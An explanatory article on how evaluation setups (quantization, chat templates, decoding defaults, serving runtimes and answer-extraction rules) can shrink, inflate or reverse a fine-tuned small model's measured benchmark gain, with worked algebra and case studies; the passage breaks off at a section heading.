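# How quantization, chat templates and decoding settings can reverse a measured fine-tuning gain

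## What is being compared when a fine-tuned model is scored against its baseline?

A language model consists of weights, often billions of numbers, which a program uses to compute how probable each possible next piece of text is. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, such as worked maths solutions or customer-service conversations. To find out whether the extra training helped, developers usually run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and compare the percentage of correct answers before and after. The model before fine-tuning is the baseline. The fine-tuning gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the baseline's score, in percentage points, and it can be negative.

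A fine-tuned model and its baseline are not always scored under the same conditions. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 1.5 billion weights, compresses it to roughly 4 bits per weight, runs it on a laptop in Ollama (a program for running models locally) and scores it with a short script. Rather than spend another evening rerunning the baseline, the developer subtracts the score in the publisher's table, which was measured with 16-bit weights, a different evaluation program and a different prompt. The difference between the two scores then combines the effect of training with the effects of all those changes, and the developer can't separate them from that number alone.

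The evaluation setup, or evaluation path, is everything between the weights and the reported score: numerical precision, prompt format, decoding settings, serving runtime and scoring rule. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) treats a score as the product of this whole setup. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a joint property of the model, the prompt, the evaluation program and possibly the computing environment. Readers often cannot reconstruct the setup from a published table. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) found that only 36 percent of 2,257 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally and released no code named the software that ran the model.

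### What fine-tuning produces

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete new checkpoint (a saved set of weights). To use fewer resources, developers can instead freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as the leading adapter method. For a weight matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape, and adds that product to the original. According to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, an adapter of rank r has about r × (d_in + d_out) trainable numbers, while the full matrix has d_in × d_out. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than one percent of the full matrix's 16.8 million.

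A developer can keep the adapter separate when the model runs or merge it into a copy of the base weights. "The fine-tuned model" can therefore mean 16-bit base weights plus an adapter, 4-bit base weights plus the same adapter, or a merged copy later rounded to 4 bits. These versions may give different answers even though they come from the same training run.

### From one question to one mark

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, and the model has to work out how much she earns a day. She sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and earns 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. lm-evaluation-harness is a widely used open-source evaluation program. Its documentation, *Concepts & Architecture*, describes the path of such a question from dataset item to prompt, model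 response, filter and score, and each stage has settings.

The evaluation program first builds a prompt by writing instructions around the question. Inspect Evals and EvalScope both report GSM8K accuracy, but their default prompts differ. The Inspect Evals prompt has ten worked examples before the question and an instruction to begin the last line with "ANSWER:". The EvalScope prompt has four worked examples and an instruction to put the result inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`.

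Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with the role of system (general instructions), user or assistant. The model, however, only continues a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments and symbols in its vocabulary. The **chat template** is the program that turns the list into that exact sequence and adds control tokens to mark who is speaking. Formats vary even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, in the Transformers library documentation, shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr mark the user's turn with different tokens, although both are based on Mistral-7B.

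Evaluators can choose whether to apply the chat template. In lm-evaluation-harness, an optional flag applies it. According to the harness's *Chat Templates*, this flag also formats the worked examples as alternating turns and removes the space that normally separates a prompt from its answer. Adding a system message also changes the sequence, as does adding the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of starting a reply. The template normally includes the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a sequence. If the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) adds its own, the model receives two, and Hugging Face warns that such duplicates hurt performance.

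In the forward pass, the network combines the tokens with its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The numerical precision of the weights affects this calculation. Model publishers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, and 7 billion of those occupy about 14 GB. Quantization rounds the weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 levels, so a typical method records a common scale for each block of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest level. If the levels lie 0.1 apart, weights of 0.27 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The file shrinks to roughly a quarter of its 16-bit size, and every later calculation uses slightly different weights.

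NF4, LLM.int8() and Q4_K_M are three common quantized formats for small models. The first two belong to the bitsandbytes library, and Transformers can load a model in either. NF4 stores weights in 4 bits but does the arithmetic at higher precision. LLM.int8() uses 8 bits and also rounds most activations, the intermediate values passed between layers. Q4_K_M is a format of roughly 4 bits used by llama.cpp and Ollama. A label such as "INT4" is not enough to identify a quantized model. Verma lists what else an evaluator would need, including the rounding method, block size, any calibration data, activation precision and the layers left unrounded.

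The **serving runtime** is the software that loads the weights and runs these passes. Pape and colleagues call it an inference engine and counted 200 of them in January 2026. Transformers often serves as the reference. vLLM and SGLang are designed for high throughput on graphics processors. llama.cpp is popular on ordinary computers and reads models in its own file format, GGUF, and Ollama is a wrapper around llama.cpp. Masoudian and colleagues point out that runtimes can differ in how they render chat templates, split text into tokens, set sampling parameters and clean up the output. Even when all of these match, runtimes may add long sums in different orders. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order can change the last digits of a probability.

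**The choice of each token.** Suppose the model has written "16 − 3 − 4 =" and gives "9" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.3 and "13" a probability of 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "9". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and would write "9" in about six runs out of ten. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of lecture notes on text generation, covers the two usual adjustments to sampling:

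- Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 0.5 the three values become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total reaches p. At p = 0.8, "13" drops out and the other two share the probability two to one.

Many runtimes also offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already occurred. This can cause errors in arithmetic, where the same figures have to recur. If the evaluator doesn't specify these decoding settings, they come from the runtime's defaults or from a generation configuration saved with the model.

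The runtime appends the chosen token and runs the network again, so one different token early can change everything after it. A model that writes "8" eggs will probably go on to write 16 dollars. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in rounding can still change which one ranks higher.

Generation ends when the model produces an end token, a stop string set by the evaluator appears, or the output reaches its maximum length. If the length limit cuts the output off just after "9 × 2 =", there is no answer to mark even though the reasoning is sound.

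**Extraction and the mark.** A further rule, usually a text pattern, picks the answer out of the response. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters*, an evaluator can apply several such rules to the same outputs and get a separate score from each. The program comes with two rules for GSM8K, strict matching, which accepts a number directly after the marker "####", and flexible extraction, which takes the last number in the text. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on faster model serving, documents how each can go wrong. In the Janet's eggs problem, the same faults would make strict matching reject a correct response with a dollar sign between the marker and the 18, and make flexible extraction read 95 from a response that gives 18 and then adds a line such as "Confidence: 95%".

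The program compares the extracted answer with the correct one, 18, marks it right or wrong, and averages the results over all questions. Two runs can have the same average but get different questions right. The disagreement rate measures how often two runs differ. Pape and colleagues count the questions on which the runs give different answers, whereas Masoudian and colleagues count those on which one run is right and the other wrong. If one run answers 16 and the other 26, only the first method counts a disagreement, because both answers are wrong.

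### Scoring without generated text

An evaluation program can also score a multiple-choice benchmark without having the model generate text. It gives the model the question and measures the probability the model assigns to each listed option as a continuation. Temperature, length limits and extraction rules then don't affect the score, but the prompt, template, precision and runtime still do.

A multiple-choice question might ask what H2O is and offer hydrogen, water, oxygen and salt as options. In cloze scoring, the program compares the probabilities of the four words. In lettered scoring, it prints the options beside the letters A to D and compares the probabilities of the letters. Lettered scoring depends on the model connecting each letter with its option and on the program checking the position where the letter would come. If the model would start its reply with "The answer is", the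 first position is the wrong one to check.

Cloze scoring puts long options at a disadvantage because it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, and each additional token lowers the total. EleutherAI, the research group behind lm-evaluation-harness, describes a correction that divides the total by the option's length in bytes, which can change which option wins. For example, an option with a total of −6 over 4 bytes beats one with −9 over 18 bytes on the plain sum, but the longer option wins per byte, with −0.5 against −1.5. With either method, the model gets the mark if the correct option has the highest score.

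The lm-evaluation-harness cannot use this method through interfaces that accept only chat messages. A developer who moves a model to a server with such an interface may have to score generated answers instead, which is a different measurement under the same benchmark name.

### Why small models are exposed

This applies to models of any size, but those with a few billion weights or fewer have less room for error. People choose them for limited hardware, so they often run them quantized in local software such as llama.cpp or Ollama, while the published baseline may come from 16-bit weights on a server.

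Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) note in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* that small models also tend to score near the bottom of the scale. Evaluators also score them with prompts and detectors designed for larger models. On a four-option test, guessing earns 25 percent. A model that always answers "B" scores the share of questions whose correct answer is B, so a setting that shifts its preference to "C" can change the score without any change in knowledge. On GSM8K, a model at 4 percent has about 53 correct answers, and a strict extraction rule can cause a large share of them to be marked wrong.

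Fine-tuning gains are often small. Three points on GSM8K is about 40 questions. If strict matching rejects 40 correct answers from the fine-tuned model because of a dollar sign, and none from the baseline, a true gain of three points disappears.

### Matched and crossed comparisons

A matched comparison evaluates both models with the same setup, while a crossed comparison uses different setups, as when the laptop model is compared with the publisher's table. The setup effect is the change in one model's score when only the setup changes, and a crossed comparison mixes this effect into the supposed gain. Pape and colleagues advise rerunning the comparison on one runtime when the setup behind a competing result is undocumented.

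A matched comparison removes the setup effect only to the extent that the effect is equal for both models. If a new setup lowers both scores by five points, the gain stays the same. If it lowers the fine-tuned model's score by five points and the baseline's by one, the gain shrinks by four. This difference between the matched gains under two setups is the interaction. Abbas and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for quantization, explaining that measurement error that is the same on both sides can make a real change look smaller, but only error that differs between the sides can create a change or reverse one.

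The same command can also evaluate two models under different conditions. If each model comes with its own chat template, applying the template turns the question about Janet's eggs into a different token sequence for each model. If the fine-tuned model's folder contains its own generation configuration, the same command may decode one model greedily and sample from the other.

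## How can the evaluation setup turn a gain into a loss?

Write S(model, setup) for the score of a model under an evaluation setup. A baseline B, a fine-tuned model F and two setups p and q give four possible scores. Let p be the publisher's 16-bit server setup and q the developer's 4-bit laptop setup. The two matched gains are then

G_p = S(F,p) − S(B,p) and G_q = S(F,q) − S(B,q).

The crossed comparison between the laptop score and the publisher's table is neither of these. It is S(F,q) − S(B,p), and adding and subtracting S(F,p) splits it into two parts:

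S(F,q) − S(B,p) = [S(F,p) − S(B,p)] + [S(F,q) − S(F,p)].

The left bracket is the matched gain under p, and the right bracket is the setup effect on the fine-tuned model. The result is negative whenever moving to q lowers the fine-tuned model's score by more than training raised it. This can happen even if the move affects both models equally. If the laptop setup lowers every model's score by seven points, a true gain of five points becomes an apparent loss of two.

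A matched comparison needs a more specific fault before its sign changes. The gain under q equals the gain under p plus the interaction:

G_q = G_p + I, where I = [S(F,q) − S(F,p)] − [S(B,q) − S(B,p)].

If the gain is +5 under setup p, it is negative under setup q only when I is below −5. Changing the setup therefore reverses a gain only if it lowers the fine-tuned model's score relative to the baseline's by more than the original gain.

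### A crossed comparison on medical questions in Tetun

In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) report all four scores for a model trained on medical questions in Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. They translated 39,077 medical question-and-answer pairs from English with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used them to fine-tune six Gemma and LLaMA models with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a 4-bit base model. The test was 325 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination, also translated. For the best model, Gemma 4 12B, they scored the baseline and the fine-tuned version in both NF4 and BF16, a 16-bit format. For the BF16 run, they merged the adapter into the 16-bit weights.

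| Gemma 4 12B | NF4 | BF16 | NF4 minus BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.64% (158 right) | 55.19% (180 right) | −6.55 |
| Fine-tuned | 53.89% (175 right) | 60.94% (198 right) | −7.05 |
| Matched gain | +5.25 | +5.75 | −0.50 |

The percentages are unweighted averages over the three steps of the examination, which have 94, 109 and 122 questions. The number of correct answers can be calculated from the accuracy on each step. Pooling all 325 questions would change each percentage by at most 0.2 points.

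The matched gains are almost the same, 17 questions in NF4 and 18 in BF16, so the interaction is one question. The setup effect is much larger. Switching from BF16 to NF4 lowers the baseline's score by 22 questions and the fine-tuned model's by 23, more than training added. Comparing the fine-tuned model in NF4 with the baseline in BF16 therefore gives 53.89 − 55.19 = −1.30 points, or 5.75 − 7.05 in the decomposition.

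Crossing the setups the other way inflates the gain. The merged BF16 model beats the NF4 baseline by 60.94 − 48.64 = 12.30 points, more than twice either matched gain. The average of the two crossed differences, 5.5 points, equals the average of the two matched gains because both averages use the same four scores. A crossed comparison is therefore biased against whichever model ran in the weaker setup. Developers will tend to understate the gain if they compress the new model and copy the baseline from a table, and will overstate it if they run the baseline in a convenient 4-bit version and the new model at full precision.

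De Jesus and Nunes reported the matched comparisons and noted that the NF4 fine-tuned model remained below the BF16 baseline. They scored a baseline only for Gemma 4 12B. To find out what training did for LLaMA 3.2 3B, one of the other five models, a reader would need a baseline from elsewhere and would probably end up with a crossed comparison.

The difference of −1.30 points is a net difference of five questions (175 right answers against 180), which does not exceed sampling noise. An exact paired test uses only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if there were only five such questions and the baseline got all of them right. Even then, the probability would be 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.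 If the models disagreed on more questions, the evidence would be weaker. A split of 10 to 5, for example, has a probability of about 0.30. The direction of the difference also varies by examination step. The fine-tuned NF4 model is four questions ahead of the BF16 baseline on Step 1, eight behind on Step 2 and one behind on Step 3. The gain of more than five points disappears in this comparison, but the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is worse.

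A significance test offers little protection against crossed comparisons. The matched gain of 17 questions would be significant only if the two NF4 models differed in correctness on no more than roughly 65 questions, which can't be determined from the accuracies alone. The inflated difference of 12.30 points, or 40 questions, is significant under any pattern of answers that fits the totals. It is the most misleading of the four differences between a fine-tuned score and a baseline score, and the only one certain to be significant.

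### Equal and unequal scoring errors

Even when the base and fine-tuned models are evaluated under the same settings, those settings can affect the two models differently. The scoring rule is a useful example because its mistakes are easy to count.

A scorer can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of truly correct answers that it marks right. Its specificity, c, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If a model's true accuracy is π, its measured accuracy is

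m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

The part sπ counts correct answers that the scorer recognises, and the rest counts wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Abbas and colleagues use this formula to compare one model at two precisions. The same algebra applies to a baseline and a fine-tuned model, each with its own s and c:

m_F − m_B = (s_B + c_B − 1)(π_F − π_B) + (s_F − s_B)π_F − (c_F − c_B)(1 − π_F).

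To derive it, we first score the fine-tuned model's answers with the baseline's error rates, which makes the measured difference equal to the true gain multiplied by s_B + c_B − 1. We then replace those rates with the fine-tuned model's own. The change in sensitivity affects its correct answers, a share π_F of the total, and the change in specificity affects its wrong answers, a share 1 − π_F.

If the scorer has the same error rates for both models, the last two products are zero. The measured gain is then the true gain times s + c − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It's 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that marks at random. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this error model to language models that grade other models' answers, and illustrate it with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.7. If two models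 have true accuracies of 60 and 65 percent, this judge would score them at 66 and 69 percent on average. Both scores are too high because the judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers, and the five-point gain shrinks to three.

A scorer with the same error rates for both models can turn a gain into a loss only if s + c is less than 1, meaning that it accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. Equal error rates can still create an interaction. The judge in this example treats both models alike, yet it has an interaction of −2 points compared with a perfect scorer. An interaction alone therefore doesn't prove that a scorer favours one model, but an interaction larger than the gain does, provided the scorer is better than chance.

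Unequal error can reverse the result. The following numbers are invented. The baseline's true accuracy is 60 percent and the fine-tuned model's is 65 percent. The scorer never accepts a wrong answer. It extracts 95 percent of the baseline's correct answers but only 80 percent of the fine-tuned model's, perhaps because training taught the model to write out the chosen option where the extraction rule looks for a letter. The measured scores are

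0.95 × 60 = 57 percent for the baseline and 0.80 × 65 = 52 percent for the fine-tuned model.

A true gain of five points has become a measured loss of five, even though both models ran under identical settings. In the formula, the true gain contributes 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points and the lower sensitivity contributes −0.15 × 65 = −9.75.

A smaller difference in how often the scorer catches each model's correct answers can also reverse the result. With no false positives, the sign reverses when s_F/s_B falls below π_B/π_F. In the invented case, that happens when the scorer catches fewer than 87.7 percent of the fine-tuned model's correct answers. If the true gain were only two points, from 60 to 62 percent, the limit would be 91.9 percent. An extraction rule that caught 95 percent of the base model's correct answers but 91 percent of the fine-tuned model's would then turn the gain into a measured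 loss.

The model's accuracy determines which kind of scoring error matters more. At 10 percent accuracy, a scorer that accepts five percent more of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers adds 4.5 points to the measured gain, while one that rejects five percent more of its correct answers subtracts only half a point. For small models with low accuracy, the greater risk is therefore a scorer that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

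### How training changes what the scorer finds

Training often changes how a model writes its answers, so unequal extraction is a realistic problem. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026), from Baidu, reports a case that closely follows the invented example. Li, Yuan and Xu tested a model on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, before and after further training on raw text. The score fell from 47.27 to 25.14, although the share of responses that began with the right answer rose from 50.39 to 69.25 percent. The scorer accepted 99.82 percent of these correct answers from the original model but only 37.34 percent from the further-trained one, which kept writing after giving the answer.

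With the share of responses that begin correctly as a proxy for π and the acceptance rate as a proxy for s, the formula predicts a change of −24.4 points. The measured change was −22.1, so unequal sensitivity accounts for nearly all of the loss. Li and colleagues traced the fault to the training code, which had left the end-of-text token out of the training signal, so the model did not learn when to stop. When they restored the token to the signal without changing the data, the score rose to 66.44.

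The score of 66.44 comes from a newly trained model, so it isn't a corrected score for the old outputs. The earlier low score was a poor measure of reasoning, but it fairly reflected a real defect, since a model that can't stop writing would bother anyone who used it.

Unequal answer extraction can also put the baseline at a disadvantage. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, a study of legal question answering in Bangladesh, audits outputs that the parser could not extract an answer from.

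*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) reports that, in Bangla, the parser failed on 19.1 percent of outputs from the baseline with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.8 percent of those from its fine-tuned version. The rates were 26.1 and 0.2 percent at 2 billion parameters, and 7.6 and 2.3 percent at 4 billion. These rates are upper limits on the correct answers the parser could have missed, since some unreadable outputs probably contained no answer. The parser's sensitivity could still differ between the baseline and fine-tuned models by more than many fine-tuning gains.

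The same stored outputs can even produce gains with opposite signs. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with a successor trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Both models answered 500 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The baseline tended to state its answer in a sentence, while the trained model tended to put the letter inside `\boxed{}`. Lyu then scored the outputs with extraction programs from public code:

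- Two programs that read only the contents of `\boxed{}` gave a gain of 30.6 points.
- A program from the Qwen2.5-Math code, which also looks for letters in the surrounding text, gave a gain of 1.0 point.
- A program from OpenAI's simple-evals, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", gave a loss of 1.8 points.

To find out which figure was closest to the truth, Lyu had language models read the full responses to a sample of 80 of the questions. They judged both models to be 90 percent accurate, so the 30.6-point gain on these questions came almost entirely from where the trained model wrote its answers. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which extraction programs to pair with the benchmark, so the result doesn't show that any published gain is wrong. The effect also depends on the two models writing their answers in different places. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another method,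 the baseline already used the box when the prompt asked for it, and almost none of the reported gain came from format.

Using a language model as judge instead of an extraction rule doesn't remove the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, neither of which is a fine-tuned version of the other, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge was given each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better, but it came out 12.7 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 11.5 points behind with Gemma 4 31B.

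Fiedler's error rates for the Gemma 4 31B judge show that the reversal comes from the gap in sensitivity. The judge's sensitivity was 0.975 for Qwen's answers and 0.746 for Gemma 3's, and its specificity was 0.553 and 0.435, respectively. With Qwen as the baseline, the true difference contributes +2.5 points to the formula, the gap in sensitivity −17.5 and the gap in specificity +2.8. The total is −12.2, close to the measured −11.5. The two needn't match exactly, because Fiedler estimated the error rates on a separate third of the questions.

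If s and c are known, solving the formula for the true accuracy gives π = (m + c − 1)/(s + c − 1). This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from epidemiology, which Lee and colleagues recommend for judges. It needs the right error rates for each model. When Fiedler applied Qwen's rates to both models, the estimated difference moved further from the truth, to −21.8 points with Gemma 4 31B as judge and −33.0 with Mistral Large. Dividing by s + c − 1, which is less than 1, magnified the part of the difference that came from unequal error rates.

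### Four scoring rules, four results

The widest range of results for one small model comes from Abbas and colleagues. They tested quantization rather than fine-tuning, comparing SmolLM2-1.7B in float16, a 16-bit format, with the same model in NF4. Here, the float16 model stands in for the baseline and the NF4 copy for the fine-tuned model. Both answered the same 2,000 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark in which the model has to choose between a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and only the scoring rule changed between comparisons.

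| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy from float16 to NF4 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability per token | +9.8 points | Yes |
| Cloze, summed log-probability | +0.8 points | No |
| Lettered, options in their released order | −13.6 points | Yes |
| Lettered, averaged over two option orders | −7.3 points | Yes |

Each row is a matched comparison, so crossed setups don't explain any of the disagreement. The interaction between average cloze scoring and lettered scoring in the released order is −23.4 points, more than twice the size of the apparent 9.8-point improvement. An evaluator who used only one of these rules could report a statistically significant gain or loss from quantization, depending on the rule.

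The order of the options is part of the explanation. The released version of HaluEval always lists the correct answer first, so a model that always chose "A" would score 100 percent. SmolLM2-135M, a smaller relative, came close to doing that, scoring 97.5 percent in the released order, 0.5 percent with the options reversed and 47.6 percent under cloze scoring, where the model never sees the options side by side. TinyLlama-1.1B leaned the other way, scoring 18.8 percent in the released order and 80.2 percent in reverse. In all eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, NF4 significantly changed how often the model chose the first option, upwards in five and downwards in three, which changes accuracy under lettered scoring.

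Option position explains at most part of the loss. HaluEval has two options per question, so averaging over both orders puts each answer in each position equally often, and the change was still −7.3 points. Abbas and colleagues then rescored HaluEval and two other benchmarks with every option in every position. Across all models, the resulting changes barely correlated with those from cloze scoring (0.13).

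The disagreement also extends beyond SmolLM2-1.7B. Across 64 changes, covering eight models, two quantized formats and four sets of questions, the correlation between cloze and lettered results was 0.10. Some disagreement is inevitable with a limited number of questions, so Abbas and colleagues estimated how much by repeatedly splitting the questions into random halves and comparing the changes measured on each half. Noise of that size would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.77. Eighteen of the 64 changes were significant under at least one of the two methods, and the methods agreed on the direction of only ten of those. In three cases, both methods found significant effects, but in opposite directions.

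Different cloze scoring rules can also give different results. Abbas and colleagues found ten significant changes when they averaged the log-probability over an option's tokens. Only one stayed significant in the same direction both when they used the plain sum and when they subtracted the option's log-probability without the question. None of the six significant effects of NF4 on HaluEval held under both alternative rules.

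These sizes don't carry over to fine-tuning, which changes a model in other ways than rounding does. The algebra still applies, and it is still hard to decide which result to believe. For generated answers, a person can read the response to establish what the model said. A multiple-choice score based on probabilities can't be checked this way, because the scoring rule itself defines the model's choice. Lettered scoring isn't always worse than cloze scoring. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, four of the eight models scored higher with lettered scoring, while three others fell to the level of guessing.

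For small models, Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring under more than one normalisation. They would treat an effect as established only when the results agree in sign and significance. The 9.8-point improvement of SmolLM2-1.7B fails that test because it falls to an insignificant 0.8 points under the plain sum.

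## How far does a score move when only the serving software changes?

To isolate the effect of the serving runtime, an evaluator has to change only the program that runs the model and keep the weights, prompt, decoding settings and scoring rule the same. Pape and colleagues did this for five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They ran each model in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and LMDeploy and compared the results with those from Transformers.

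Every runtime loaded the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format, decoded greedily and processed one question at a time on an H100 graphics processor. The researchers applied the chat template themselves and passed the finished text to each runtime, so that no runtime would format the conversation in its own way. The benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school math problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each score is an average over 12 random seeds. Outside SimpleQA, most scores were identical for all 12 seeds, so the differences between runtimes are largely repeatable.

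The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score across the six runtimes, in points.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

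DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers, had the largest gap. On GSM8K it scored 78.47 percent in Transformers and 61.87 percent in Ollama, a net loss of 219 correct answers out of 1,319. Llama 3.1 8B lost about ten points with the same switch, from 84.23 to 74.30 percent, while the three Qwen3 models hardly changed.

The DeepSeek model's final answers in Ollama differed from those in Transformers on 361 GSM8K questions (27.37 percent). This count includes questions where both answers were wrong but different. Since the net loss was 219 correct answers, between 219 and 290 answers must have changed from right to wrong, and at most 71 from wrong to right.

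Pape and colleagues didn't compare any model with a fine-tuned version of itself. But if a fine-tuned DeepSeek model lost 16.6 points in Ollama, as the original did, training would have to add more than that for it to outscore the original running in Transformers.

The five models lost very different amounts in Ollama, so even a matched comparison there could mislead. Llama 3.1 8B leads the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 5.76 points when both run in Transformers and by 12.43 points when both run in Ollama.

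### An extra token and a repetition penalty

Pape and colleagues traced much of the loss in Ollama to two defaults. Ollama adds a BOS token to the start of the prompt, even in raw mode, which is supposed to leave the prompt unchanged. The Llama and DeepSeek templates had already added one, so those prompts began with two. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, where 1.0 means no penalty. Pape and colleagues corrected each default separately and scored GSM8K again.

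| GSM8K accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama with its defaults | 74.30% | 61.87% | 90.75% |
| Ollama without the added BOS token | 82.64% | 69.22% | not applicable |
| Ollama without the repetition penalty | 75.97% | 73.54% | 90.75% |
| Transformers | 84.23% | 78.47% | 90.83% |

For Llama, the BOS token accounts for 8.34 points of the 9.93-point gap to Transformers, and the penalty accounts for another 1.67. The penalty matters more for the DeepSeek model. Removing it adds 11.67 points, which is consistent with the model's long solutions, which repeat the same figures. Removing the BOS token adds 7.35 points. The two corrections sum to 19.02 points, more than the whole 16.60-point gap, so their effects probably overlap.

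The BOS problem didn't affect Qwen3 4B because its template doesn't use a BOS token. The repetition penalty changed some of the model's answers but not its total score.

LMDeploy also added a BOS token for the DeepSeek model. Removing it raised the model's GSM8K score from 73.54 to 78.24 percent, almost the same as in Transformers, but made no net difference on GPQA. Ollama's defaults also had less effect on GPQA. Removing the BOS token there added 4.55 points for Llama and 2.02 for the DeepSeek model, and removing the penalty added 2.02 and 1.52 points, respectively. An evaluator therefore can't use a default's effect on one benchmark to correct the score on another.

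A different prompt and a different penalty should affect scores on any hardware, and on L40 graphics processors the DeepSeek model's GSM8K gap was 17.21 points. When Pape and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the model still scored only about 61.7 percent in Ollama.

They tested Ollama 0.13.5, and defaults can change between releases. This default seems to have lasted, since Masoudian and colleagues found the same penalty of 1.1 in version 0.31.1.

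### Why the order of addition matters

Even with identical prompts and decoding settings, two runtimes can give different answers because they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in BF16, which has coarser steps than FP16.

In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so any result in between rounds to one of the two. Suppose the computer adds 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

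A language model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and a runtime can divide that work in many ways. Pape and colleagues identified four technical choices that affect the arithmetic or the choice of token:

- Prefix caching saves the intermediate results for the start of a prompt, so that the runtime doesn't have to recompute them when another prompt begins the same way. The runtime then processes the rest separately, which changes how it groups the sums.
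- CUDA graphs record a series of operations on the graphics processor and replay them as a unit, which saves time. Switching them off can change the results slightly.
- llama.cpp and Ollama keep the running totals of matrix multiplications in FP32, even when the weights are in FP16.
- When two tokens have exactly the same score, the PyTorch library beneath Transformers always picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy runs a parallel search and picks whichever token happens to come out first.

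Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example for prefix caching. Suppose a runtime adds up a sequence in blocks of 32 tokens, so that 128 tokens fill four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache, a runtime that handles cached and new tokens separately needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the remaining 48. The sum then has five parts instead of four, so its last digits may change.

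These choices affected accuracy less than the defaults did, and in no consistent direction. Switching off prefix caching changed GSM8K scores by at most 1.06 points. On GPQA the change ranged from −1.01 to +3.54 points, or from two questions lost to seven gained. Switching off CUDA graphs moved GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points, up for Llama in SGLang and down for the DeepSeek model in vLLM. Pape and colleagues also compared the models' internal values layer by layer and found no single layer responsible. Small differences built up through the network until the most probable token changed.

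Not every such difference is an error in the other runtime. Transformers was the reference because the comparison needed one, and its FP16 arithmetic rounds too. An added BOS token does change the prompt that the evaluator specified, but summing in a different order only gives another approximation of the same calculation.

### How one token changes the rest of the answer

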